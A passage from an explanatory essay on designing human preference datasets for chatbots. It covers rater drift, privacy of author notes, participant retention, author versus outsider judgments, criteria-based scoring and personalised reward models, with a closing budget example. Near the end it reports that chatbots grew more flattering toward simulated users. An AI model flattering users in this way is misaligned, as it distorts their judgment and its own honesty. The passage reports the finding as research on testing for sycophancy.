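Measuring the reference pairs' rejection rate to within 2 points takes about 1,400 votes a month, and somebody has to keep the old reference models running. That is possible for models with downloadable weights, but a company can retire a model that it hosts itself. Chen's team suggests that fixed prompts with saved answers would be an even stricter reference. They would also be easy to keep, but outsiders would have to judge them, and their standards may not change at the same rate as those of people judging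 answers to their own questions.

Dataset builders can also store the two kinds of judgment separately, as Chen's team recommends, by asking which answer is better and then whether each one is acceptable. The comparison should stay valid longer than the acceptability judgment. Slider scores like PRISM's probably drift too, since "Terrible" and "Perfect" depend on what people are used to. Before combining them with newer data, it would be safer to keep only each person's ranking of the answers to a prompt. Some uses need no correction. For example, a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied today should use today's standard.

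People's descriptions of what they want may change less over time than their votes. In PRISM-X, 92% of the returning participants agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences, although the share using AI every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. But it's easy to agree with your own words when a researcher shows them to you, and in the original PRISM data, people's stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for their choices.

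### Context too personal to publish

Dana's label would be far more useful with a note about why she picked the warm draft, but strangers who read the note would also learn about her friendship with her landlord and her plans to move. A dataset with notes from thousands of authors would include some from people who had asked about illness or divorce, so its most useful part would also be the hardest to release.

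PRISM published a great deal of data with its participants' permission. The team told participants in the consent form that it would release the data publicly under numeric IDs, and gave them 14 days to withdraw. Participants who change their minds later can ask the team to remove their entries, and it promises to do so within 30 days of verifying their identity. Removal doesn't affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

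The team also ran software that looks for phone numbers and email addresses. It flagged 167 pieces of participants' writing, and a manual check found no personal information in any of them. But such software won't flag a sentence like "my landlord and I had dinner on Friday", which identifies nobody by itself but might identify someone when combined with their age, country, religion and five other conversations.

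By contrast, the version of Arena's public vote log that Chen and colleagues used covers about 1.8 million votes but contains no prompts or answers. Anyone can use it to recalculate the rankings, but nobody can use it to train a reward model or have a second judge review the answers. Releases that include the text cover only parts of the period.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers a compromise. Participants asked their own ChatGPT accounts to summarize their background, preferences and recent queries, then edited the summary before submitting it. The researchers never received the full conversations, and they told participants to leave out anything sensitive. For the public release, they plan to replace each name or other identifier with the same substitute throughout a person's records, make identifying details vaguer, and then check the records together. Dana's landlord, for example,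 would become the same invented person in every entry, so a reader could still tell that the landlord who came to dinner was the one receiving the message.

A dataset builder could ask each author for two notes, a full one that stays private and a short one that the author approves for publication. In the public note, Dana might say only that the landlord is a friend and already has the official notice. The second note might take each author another minute, and the builder has to review the notes and store the private ones securely.

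The larger problem is what people leave out. Chouldechova and Mease encouraged their raters not to submit highly personal or confidential queries, because other raters would see them. They were right to do so, but it probably removed many of the queries where the owner's knowledge mattered most. A dataset of shareable notes will have the same gap, and will tend to make outsiders look like better raters than they are.

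Privacy also conflicts with the need for repeat votes. To tell carelessness from private context, researchers need a code that links each person's votes, but each conversation linked to that code gives a stranger more clues to who the person is. The median annotator contributed 26 conversations in Community Alignment and six in PRISM. A builder that wants people back later should ask them, before they leave, for permission to contact them again. Kirk and colleagues asked returning participants for fresh consent to link their new answers to their old ones.

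### Who comes back, and what they ask

About a third of the PRISM participants took part again after two years. At that rate, a builder would need to start with about 1,400 people to have 500 left. Volunteers are harder to keep. In Chen's data, only 6% of voter codes appeared over a month or more, although they accounted for 29% of the votes. Even among paid raters, many in the search experiments dropped out within a single project.

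Losing participants does the most harm when those who leave differ from those who stay. We can partly check for such differences using the original survey. In 2023, 25.3% of the PRISM participants who later returned called themselves very familiar with AI language models, compared with 28% of the full sample. The small gap is reassuring, but the returners might still differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as patience with long studies.

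A builder can recruit some new members each year alongside returning ones. If both groups judge the same models at the same time, a gap between them would show that the returners are no longer typical of the people the builder wants to represent. The builder has to pay again to survey and train the newcomers, who have no earlier votes for comparison.

The prompts have a similar problem. PRISM's prompts lean toward values and controversy because participants were instructed to write about them. They also reflect the weeks when people wrote them, with one topic about Christmas and another about the Israel–Palestine conflict. In 2025, the returning participants were talking about events that had not happened in 2023, so a test built from the old prompts gradually becomes less representative of what people ask.

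Participants can instead supply real requests they wrote for themselves. Those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ChatGPT list 100 of their recent queries, excluding any that depended on a missing attachment or an earlier conversation. The researchers chose the 15 queries from each list whose answers depended most on personal information, so results on these queries are weak evidence about requests where personal information hardly matters.

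A company that knows what its users ask can also weight an unrepresentative set of prompts to match. Suppose writing help makes up 10% of a panel's 1,000 prompts but 40% of real use. Each of those 100 prompts then counts four times, and each of the others counts two thirds. This corrects the proportions, but the weighted votes give a result only about as precise as 500 unweighted ones would. Collecting 300 more writing prompts would be better, if the company can find people who really need writing help and will judge the answers.

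## Choosing judges and combining them

Before recruiting raters, a company should decide what it wants a rating to stand for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possibilities. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT.) Raters can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. They can give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning the developer has a reason to follow their decision because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees.

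How a company should recruit and check raters depends on whether they stand in for its designers or represent the public. If they stand in for the designers, the company can reasonably test them on answers the designers have already marked and drop those whose marks differ. Ouyang's team did roughly this, and said it was aligning the models to its own preferences. The same test would bias a survey of public opinion by removing people who disagree with the company.

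Coyne also criticizes vague instructions. The InstructGPT contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the community's. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains the low agreement rates in many projects.

### What each role means for authors and outsiders

Outside raters can extend a company's judgment quite well because they can learn its guidelines and practise on examples. Prompt authors can't, and there is little point in asking them to. Dana doesn't know the company's policy on letters to landlords, and if she tried to apply it, the company would lose what she does know. The main objection to using raters this way is that it lets a few designers decide what suits everyone, which Coyne calls a risk of elitism and paternalism. But it also makes clear who is responsible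 for the result. This approach seems acceptable for a chatbot's house style but a poor way to find out whether a message suits Dana, since the designers know no more about her than the contractors do.

An author's rating is excellent evidence of whether the answer suits the author, but much weaker evidence of how long the notice period is or what other tenants want. An outsider who knows housing law can judge the notice period, and a representative group of outsiders can show what other tenants want. But a rating can be evidence only if there is something for it to be evidence of. On some questions, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy, reasonable people go on disagreeing and no fact or shared standard settles the matter. Coyne thinks it is a mistake to treat ratings as evidence on those questions.

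Coyne doubts that a single rater has any authority just from being a rater, but thinks a random or representative group might, as a "mini-legislature", if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Dana has a simpler claim to authority because the message is hers. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks them to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". It also asks them to consider the user's long-term wellbeing and allows them to voice concerns. Dana can therefore choose a draft that others find too casual, but a draft with the wrong notice period is wrong even if she prefers it.

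Coyne argues that a company can give raters real authority even though it recruits them, pays them and could ignore the result, just as governments set up independent agencies that can overrule them. In practice, companies rarely go that far. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. Researchers compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's written rules, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". It had reason to be cautious, because participants judged one prompt at a time and weren't asked to consider wider effects such as mass political persuasion. But by Coyne's definition, the participants only gave evidence, because the company made the decisions.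 Coyne warns that a developer who describes such a process as a public decision can appear to hand over responsibility while keeping the power.

### Splitting the judgment

Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, each from the people best placed to judge it. For answers to someone's own request, the most useful split is into three questions:

1. Did the answer meet the need? The author decides.
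2. Are its claims true? A checker with the right knowledge decides.
3. What should the model do for everyone who sends this prompt? Neither of them should settle this alone.

Many of the complaints people make about answers to their own prompts apply only to them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but a model that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse. The researchers had an AI model sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% of them as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%. So a developer who trains on raw complaints may be teaching the model one person's wishes about half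 the time.

A company needs several kinds of information to set a default for Dana's one-line prompt. Votes from many tenants show how common her situation is. A housing lawyer knows what happens when a tenant gets the notice wrong, and outsiders can speak for people who never sent the prompt, including landlords. The company then chooses a default and takes responsibility for it. It might choose the formal draft, followed by a question asking whether the landlord already has the official notice.

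Coyne admits that splitting the judgment doesn't show how to weigh the parts against each other. For errors that could cost someone money or harm their health, the simplest rule is to check the facts first, exclude any answer with such an error, and let the prompt's author choose among the rest. For smaller errors, the author can see the correction and vote again, as in the test that separates mistakes from private context.

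### Giving outsiders the author's note

If the person who wrote the prompt can't judge every answer, a note about the prompt's purpose can help outside raters judge them. Several experiments have measured the effect of giving raters extra context.

Malaviya and colleagues collected 2,700 human ratings on three pairs of models. Raters saw either the prompt alone or the prompt with answers to follow-up questions about the user. In a third version, the models also received those answers before replying. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

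| Who saw the context | Human raters: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie | AI judges: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% / 11% | 39% / 53% / 8% |
| Raters only | 41% / 51% / 9% | 54% / 46% / 0% |
| Raters and models | 53% / 33% / 14% | 68% / 32% / 0% |

When only the judges saw the context, the AI judges' verdict reversed but human raters' verdicts barely changed. The winner among human raters changed only when the models writing the answers saw the context too, so the change probably reflects how well each model uses what it knows about a person. A second pair of models showed the same pattern. This evidence is only suggestive, because each result for human raters comes from fewer than 100 prompts and the margin of error on a lead is about 20 points. The share of reasons that concerned style, length or formatting was also 5 to 7 percentage points lower among raters with context.

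Outside raters can be more generous when they see too little context. In *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024), crowd workers judged replies from 40 conversations about which film to watch. Workers who saw none of the earlier conversation rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. Workers agreed more about relevance as they saw more context, with kappa rising from 0.53 with none to 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it. Their agreement about usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56.

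A note telling raters what the user wants can be short. When Siro's team showed workers only the user's first request for a film instead of the whole conversation, the workers' ratings were about as consistent and took much less effort. Users in these conversations usually wanted the same kind of film throughout, so one sentence was enough. A long chat in which the user's aim changes would need a longer note.

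Judges can disagree even when they know what the asker wants. Parry and colleagues describe two judges who imagined almost the same person behind the query "is cdg airport in main paris", someone who wanted the exact distance or travel time. Agreement on that query was still close to chance (kappa of 0.08, counting the original judge). One of the two gave partial credit to any passage that placed the airport near Paris, and the other was stricter. When the researchers gave groups of judges the same written description for three queries, agreement remained much lower on the hardest query than on the other two, which suggests that some requests stay hard to judge even with a shared description.

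These experiments mostly measured whether raters agreed with one another. None of them asked the prompt's author which answer was right, so a collector should test the notes it gets from authors. After getting an author's note and vote, it can give the prompt and answers to two outsiders without the note and to two others with it. It can then compare how often each pair matches the author's vote, and whether the note moves outsiders' votes toward the model that authors prefer.

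AI judges also need a note on what the user wanted. Don-Yehiya's team had AI models rewrite answers that users had complained about, with and without the complaint. In real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the complaint and 70% when not. For the cases where only the rewrite made with the complaint fixed the problem, the researchers asked a stronger AI judge to compare the two versions without showing it the complaint. It chose the fixed version in only 34% of these cases, and otherwise chose the other version or called a tie. The 34% is rough because an automatic check decided what counted as fixed, and that check agreed only weakly with a human on real conversations (kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner test, where the researchers planted the errors themselves, the judge still chose the fixed version only 54.6% of the time.

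### Turning a preference into criteria

Authors can also write criteria for a good answer, which outsiders or an AI judge can then apply to answers that didn't exist when the author voted. Suppose Dana rates three criteria from −10 to 10: a warm tone gets +8, fewer than five lines gets +4, and repeating the official notice gets −6. The warm draft scores 12 and the formal one −6. If a model released next year writes a warm, eight-line message that doesn't repeat the notice, it scores 8 without Dana having to rate it.

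In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale at OpenAI, using the participants from the collective alignment project. People ranked four answers to a prompt from an imaginary user, rated six ready-made criteria on the same −10 to 10 scale, and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. To score a new answer, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with an average of 5 therefore adds 10 points if 16 people rated it, but 5 if one person did.

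The researchers then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. In both groups, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. The new answers were rewrites of one popular answer, which probably made them hard to tell apart.

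Criteria pooled from a crowd therefore seem more useful for predicting an average than one person's choice. The study didn't test whether a person's own criteria would predict that person's next vote, which would be the purpose of a prompt author's list. The participants also hadn't written the prompts.

Pooled criteria can also contradict each other. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral commentary and another wanted the answer to point out drawbacks for women. Hitzig's team made a shorter version of the dataset with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, but warns that this version often reflects the group's dominant views. A company that uses such a list as its default should also keep the longer one, so that others can see what the shorter list left out.

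### Re-rating a sample, and asking authors back

A company with many outside ratings and a few from authors might want to use both to estimate how often authors would prefer model A. It can start from the outsiders' figure and correct it with a sample of prompts that both groups judged:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{outsiders on all other prompts} + (\text{authors} - \text{outsiders on the sample})$$

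Suppose outsiders choose A on 58% of 4,000 prompts. On another 800 prompts that both groups judge, outsiders choose A 59% of the time and authors 52%. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 58% gives an estimate of 51% for authors.

This often doesn't give the precision of 4,800 votes. If authors and outsiders disagree on a quarter of the sample, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the 800 authors' votes alone. With these numbers, the extra votes help only if the two groups disagree on less than about a fifth of prompts. Giving the outsiders' votes less weight reduces the margin to about 3.1 points. In most of the relabelling studies on chat answers, disagreement was close to a fifth or above it, so outside votes are a weak substitute for more authors. The sample is still worth collecting because it shows how far and in which direction the two groups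 differ. It has to be random, since a sample of suspicious votes would exaggerate the difference.

Inviting authors back avoids the substitution. About two thirds of the original CoVal participants returned, and they saw only prompts they had already judged. A collector can do the same with people's own prompts. The returning author sees the old request and the old note, says whether the need still exists, and compares the new model's answer with one of the original answers, which links the new votes to the old ones. The method suits lasting needs, such as help with a job or a long illness. Dana has already moved, so she can only say which message she would have sent.

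### Learning each author's taste

An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score whoever is asking. A personalised one also uses information about the person, so the same answer can score differently for different people. A related method trains the chat model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues used this method to build a model that adapted to each PRISM participant.

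For each person, the model learns a short code that it reads before the prompt. Every code is a different blend of the same set of patterns, so the model has to learn only how much of each pattern a person gets. Training minimizes

$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \log \sigma(\Delta_u) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma(\Delta_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here Δ_u measures how far training has moved the model toward the answer this person chose and away from the one they rejected, when the model has that person's code. Δ_0 measures the same thing with a generic code, which the model uses for strangers. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. If training hasn't moved the model, Δ is 0 and the loss from each logarithm term is 0.69. At Δ = 2 the loss falls to 0.13.

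Kirk's team tested four versions of Llama, Meta's open model. The base version was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Two were copies of it trained on the 2023 votes, one on everybody's votes pooled and one with personal codes. The fourth was a Llama model that was not trained on the votes but received a written profile of the participant in its instructions. The 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, sent the same opening prompt to all four without knowing which was which, picked a favourite, and then chatted with each. They did this for the three types of conversation in the original study and for a new one about emotional wellbeing.

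| Version | Favourite first answer | Rating after chatting, compared with base (100-point scale) | Weekly price people said they would pay, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled votes | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the gain came from training on anybody's votes, and personal codes added only about 1.5 points to the rating. Length explains some of the rest, since each extra 100 characters in a first answer raised its odds of being the favourite by 57%. The personalised model still beat the base after the researchers adjusted for length. The written profile did worst, partly because it led to shorter answers. The team used small models and simple instructions, so this doesn't show that profiles would fail with the leading models of 2026.

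The gain from personal codes may be small because participants gave only about 45 scores each in 2023, or because most people want much the same thing. A code also can't contain private context. If it reflects Dana's taste for short, warm messages, the assistant might write one to a landlord who is keeping her deposit. A personalised assistant therefore needs to ask about the current request as well as learn from old votes. Participants were more comfortable with methods that ask. On average, they rated learning from explicit judgments and stated preferences 74 out of 100, and learning from things like chat history or psychological traits 53.

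GPT-4o was a poor replacement for the participants. It often failed to pick a person's favourite model, and it didn't talk like the person it was imitating. On a 10-point scale for flattering the chatbot, real users averaged 1.2 and simulated ones 3.4. On a scale for natural, informal writing, real users averaged 7.3 and simulated ones 2.3. Simulated users chose safe topics such as universal basic income, while real people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

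The chatbots changed too, and were more flattering and more opinionated with simulated users. With real people, flattery from either side tended to increase flattery from the other, but the chatbots became less flattering when simulated users became more so. A company that tests for flattery with simulated users could therefore miss how it builds up in real conversations. Kirk's team notes that newer ways of simulating people are more advanced than the one it used, so these figures may overstate the problem today.

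### Choosing a design

Different uses of the data need different combinations of judges.

| Purpose | Whose vote decides | What others add | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ranking | Authors, on requests they really have | Fact checks and outside votes on a random sample | Topic, date, ties, and the voter's age group and country |
| General reward model | Authors and outsiders on many of the same prompts | Checkers remove false answers, a representative group judges contested defaults, and the developer takes responsibility for the result | Each group's votes separately, with notes and criteria |
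| Personalised assistant | Each author, for their own answers | Fact checks, and a test for growing flattery | Votes linked to the person, with permission |
| Factual or high-risk advice | Qualified checkers | The author chooses among the answers that pass, and says which was clear and usable | Each error and its source |

Public rankings and reward models need different mixes of prompt authors and outside raters, because a ranking can average over private context, whereas a reward model may learn one author's circumstances as a general rule. The case for outside raters is clearest for high-risk advice, but the author's rating still matters there, because correct instructions don't help someone who can't follow them.

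Suppose a company has £20,000 to find out which of two versions of its chatbot serves users better, and wants to keep the data for training. In this invented budget, prompt authors and outside raters earn £15 an hour, expert checkers £45, and the staff who remove personal details from notes £20.

| Work | Amount | Minutes each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 authors bring four requests each, write a note, vote and add criteria | 4,000 | 6 | £6,000 |
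| Some authors vote again a week later | 400 | 3 | £300 |
| Two outsiders vote on a random 800 requests without the note | 1,600 | 3 | £1,200 |
| Two other outsiders vote on the same requests with the note | 1,600 | 3 | £1,200 |
| Experts check both answers to 600 requests | 600 | 10 | £4,500 |
| Staff remove personal details from the notes | 4,000 | 1.5 | £2,000 |
| 500 authors return next year to judge a new model on their four requests | 2,000 | 3 | £1,500 |
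| Total | | | £16,700 |

The remaining £3,300 covers the recruitment company's fee and replacements for people who don't take the task seriously. The experts check every legal, medical or financial request, perhaps 300 in all, and another 300 chosen at random.

The company could instead spend the £16,700 on bare votes. If each takes four minutes and costs £1, it would get 16,700 votes instead of 4,000, and the margin of error on the winner's share would shrink from about 1.5 points to 0.8. That gain is small if the votes themselves are several points off, which the company couldn't detect from bare votes alone.

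Suppose authors prefer version A on 54% of requests, outsiders without the note on 60%, and outsiders with it on 55%. On 800 requests, the gap between authors and either group of outsiders has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 6-point gap is therefore probably real, and the notes have closed most of it. Next year, the company could let outsiders with notes judge the requests of authors who don't return, at 75p a vote. If the notes had left the gap at 6 points, the company would do better to spend that money finding more authors.

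If the company has to save money, it could drop the 300 random fact checks, which cost £2,250, and keep the ones on legal, medical and financial requests. It would know less about how often users overlook ordinary errors, but would still catch the mistakes most likely to hurt someone.
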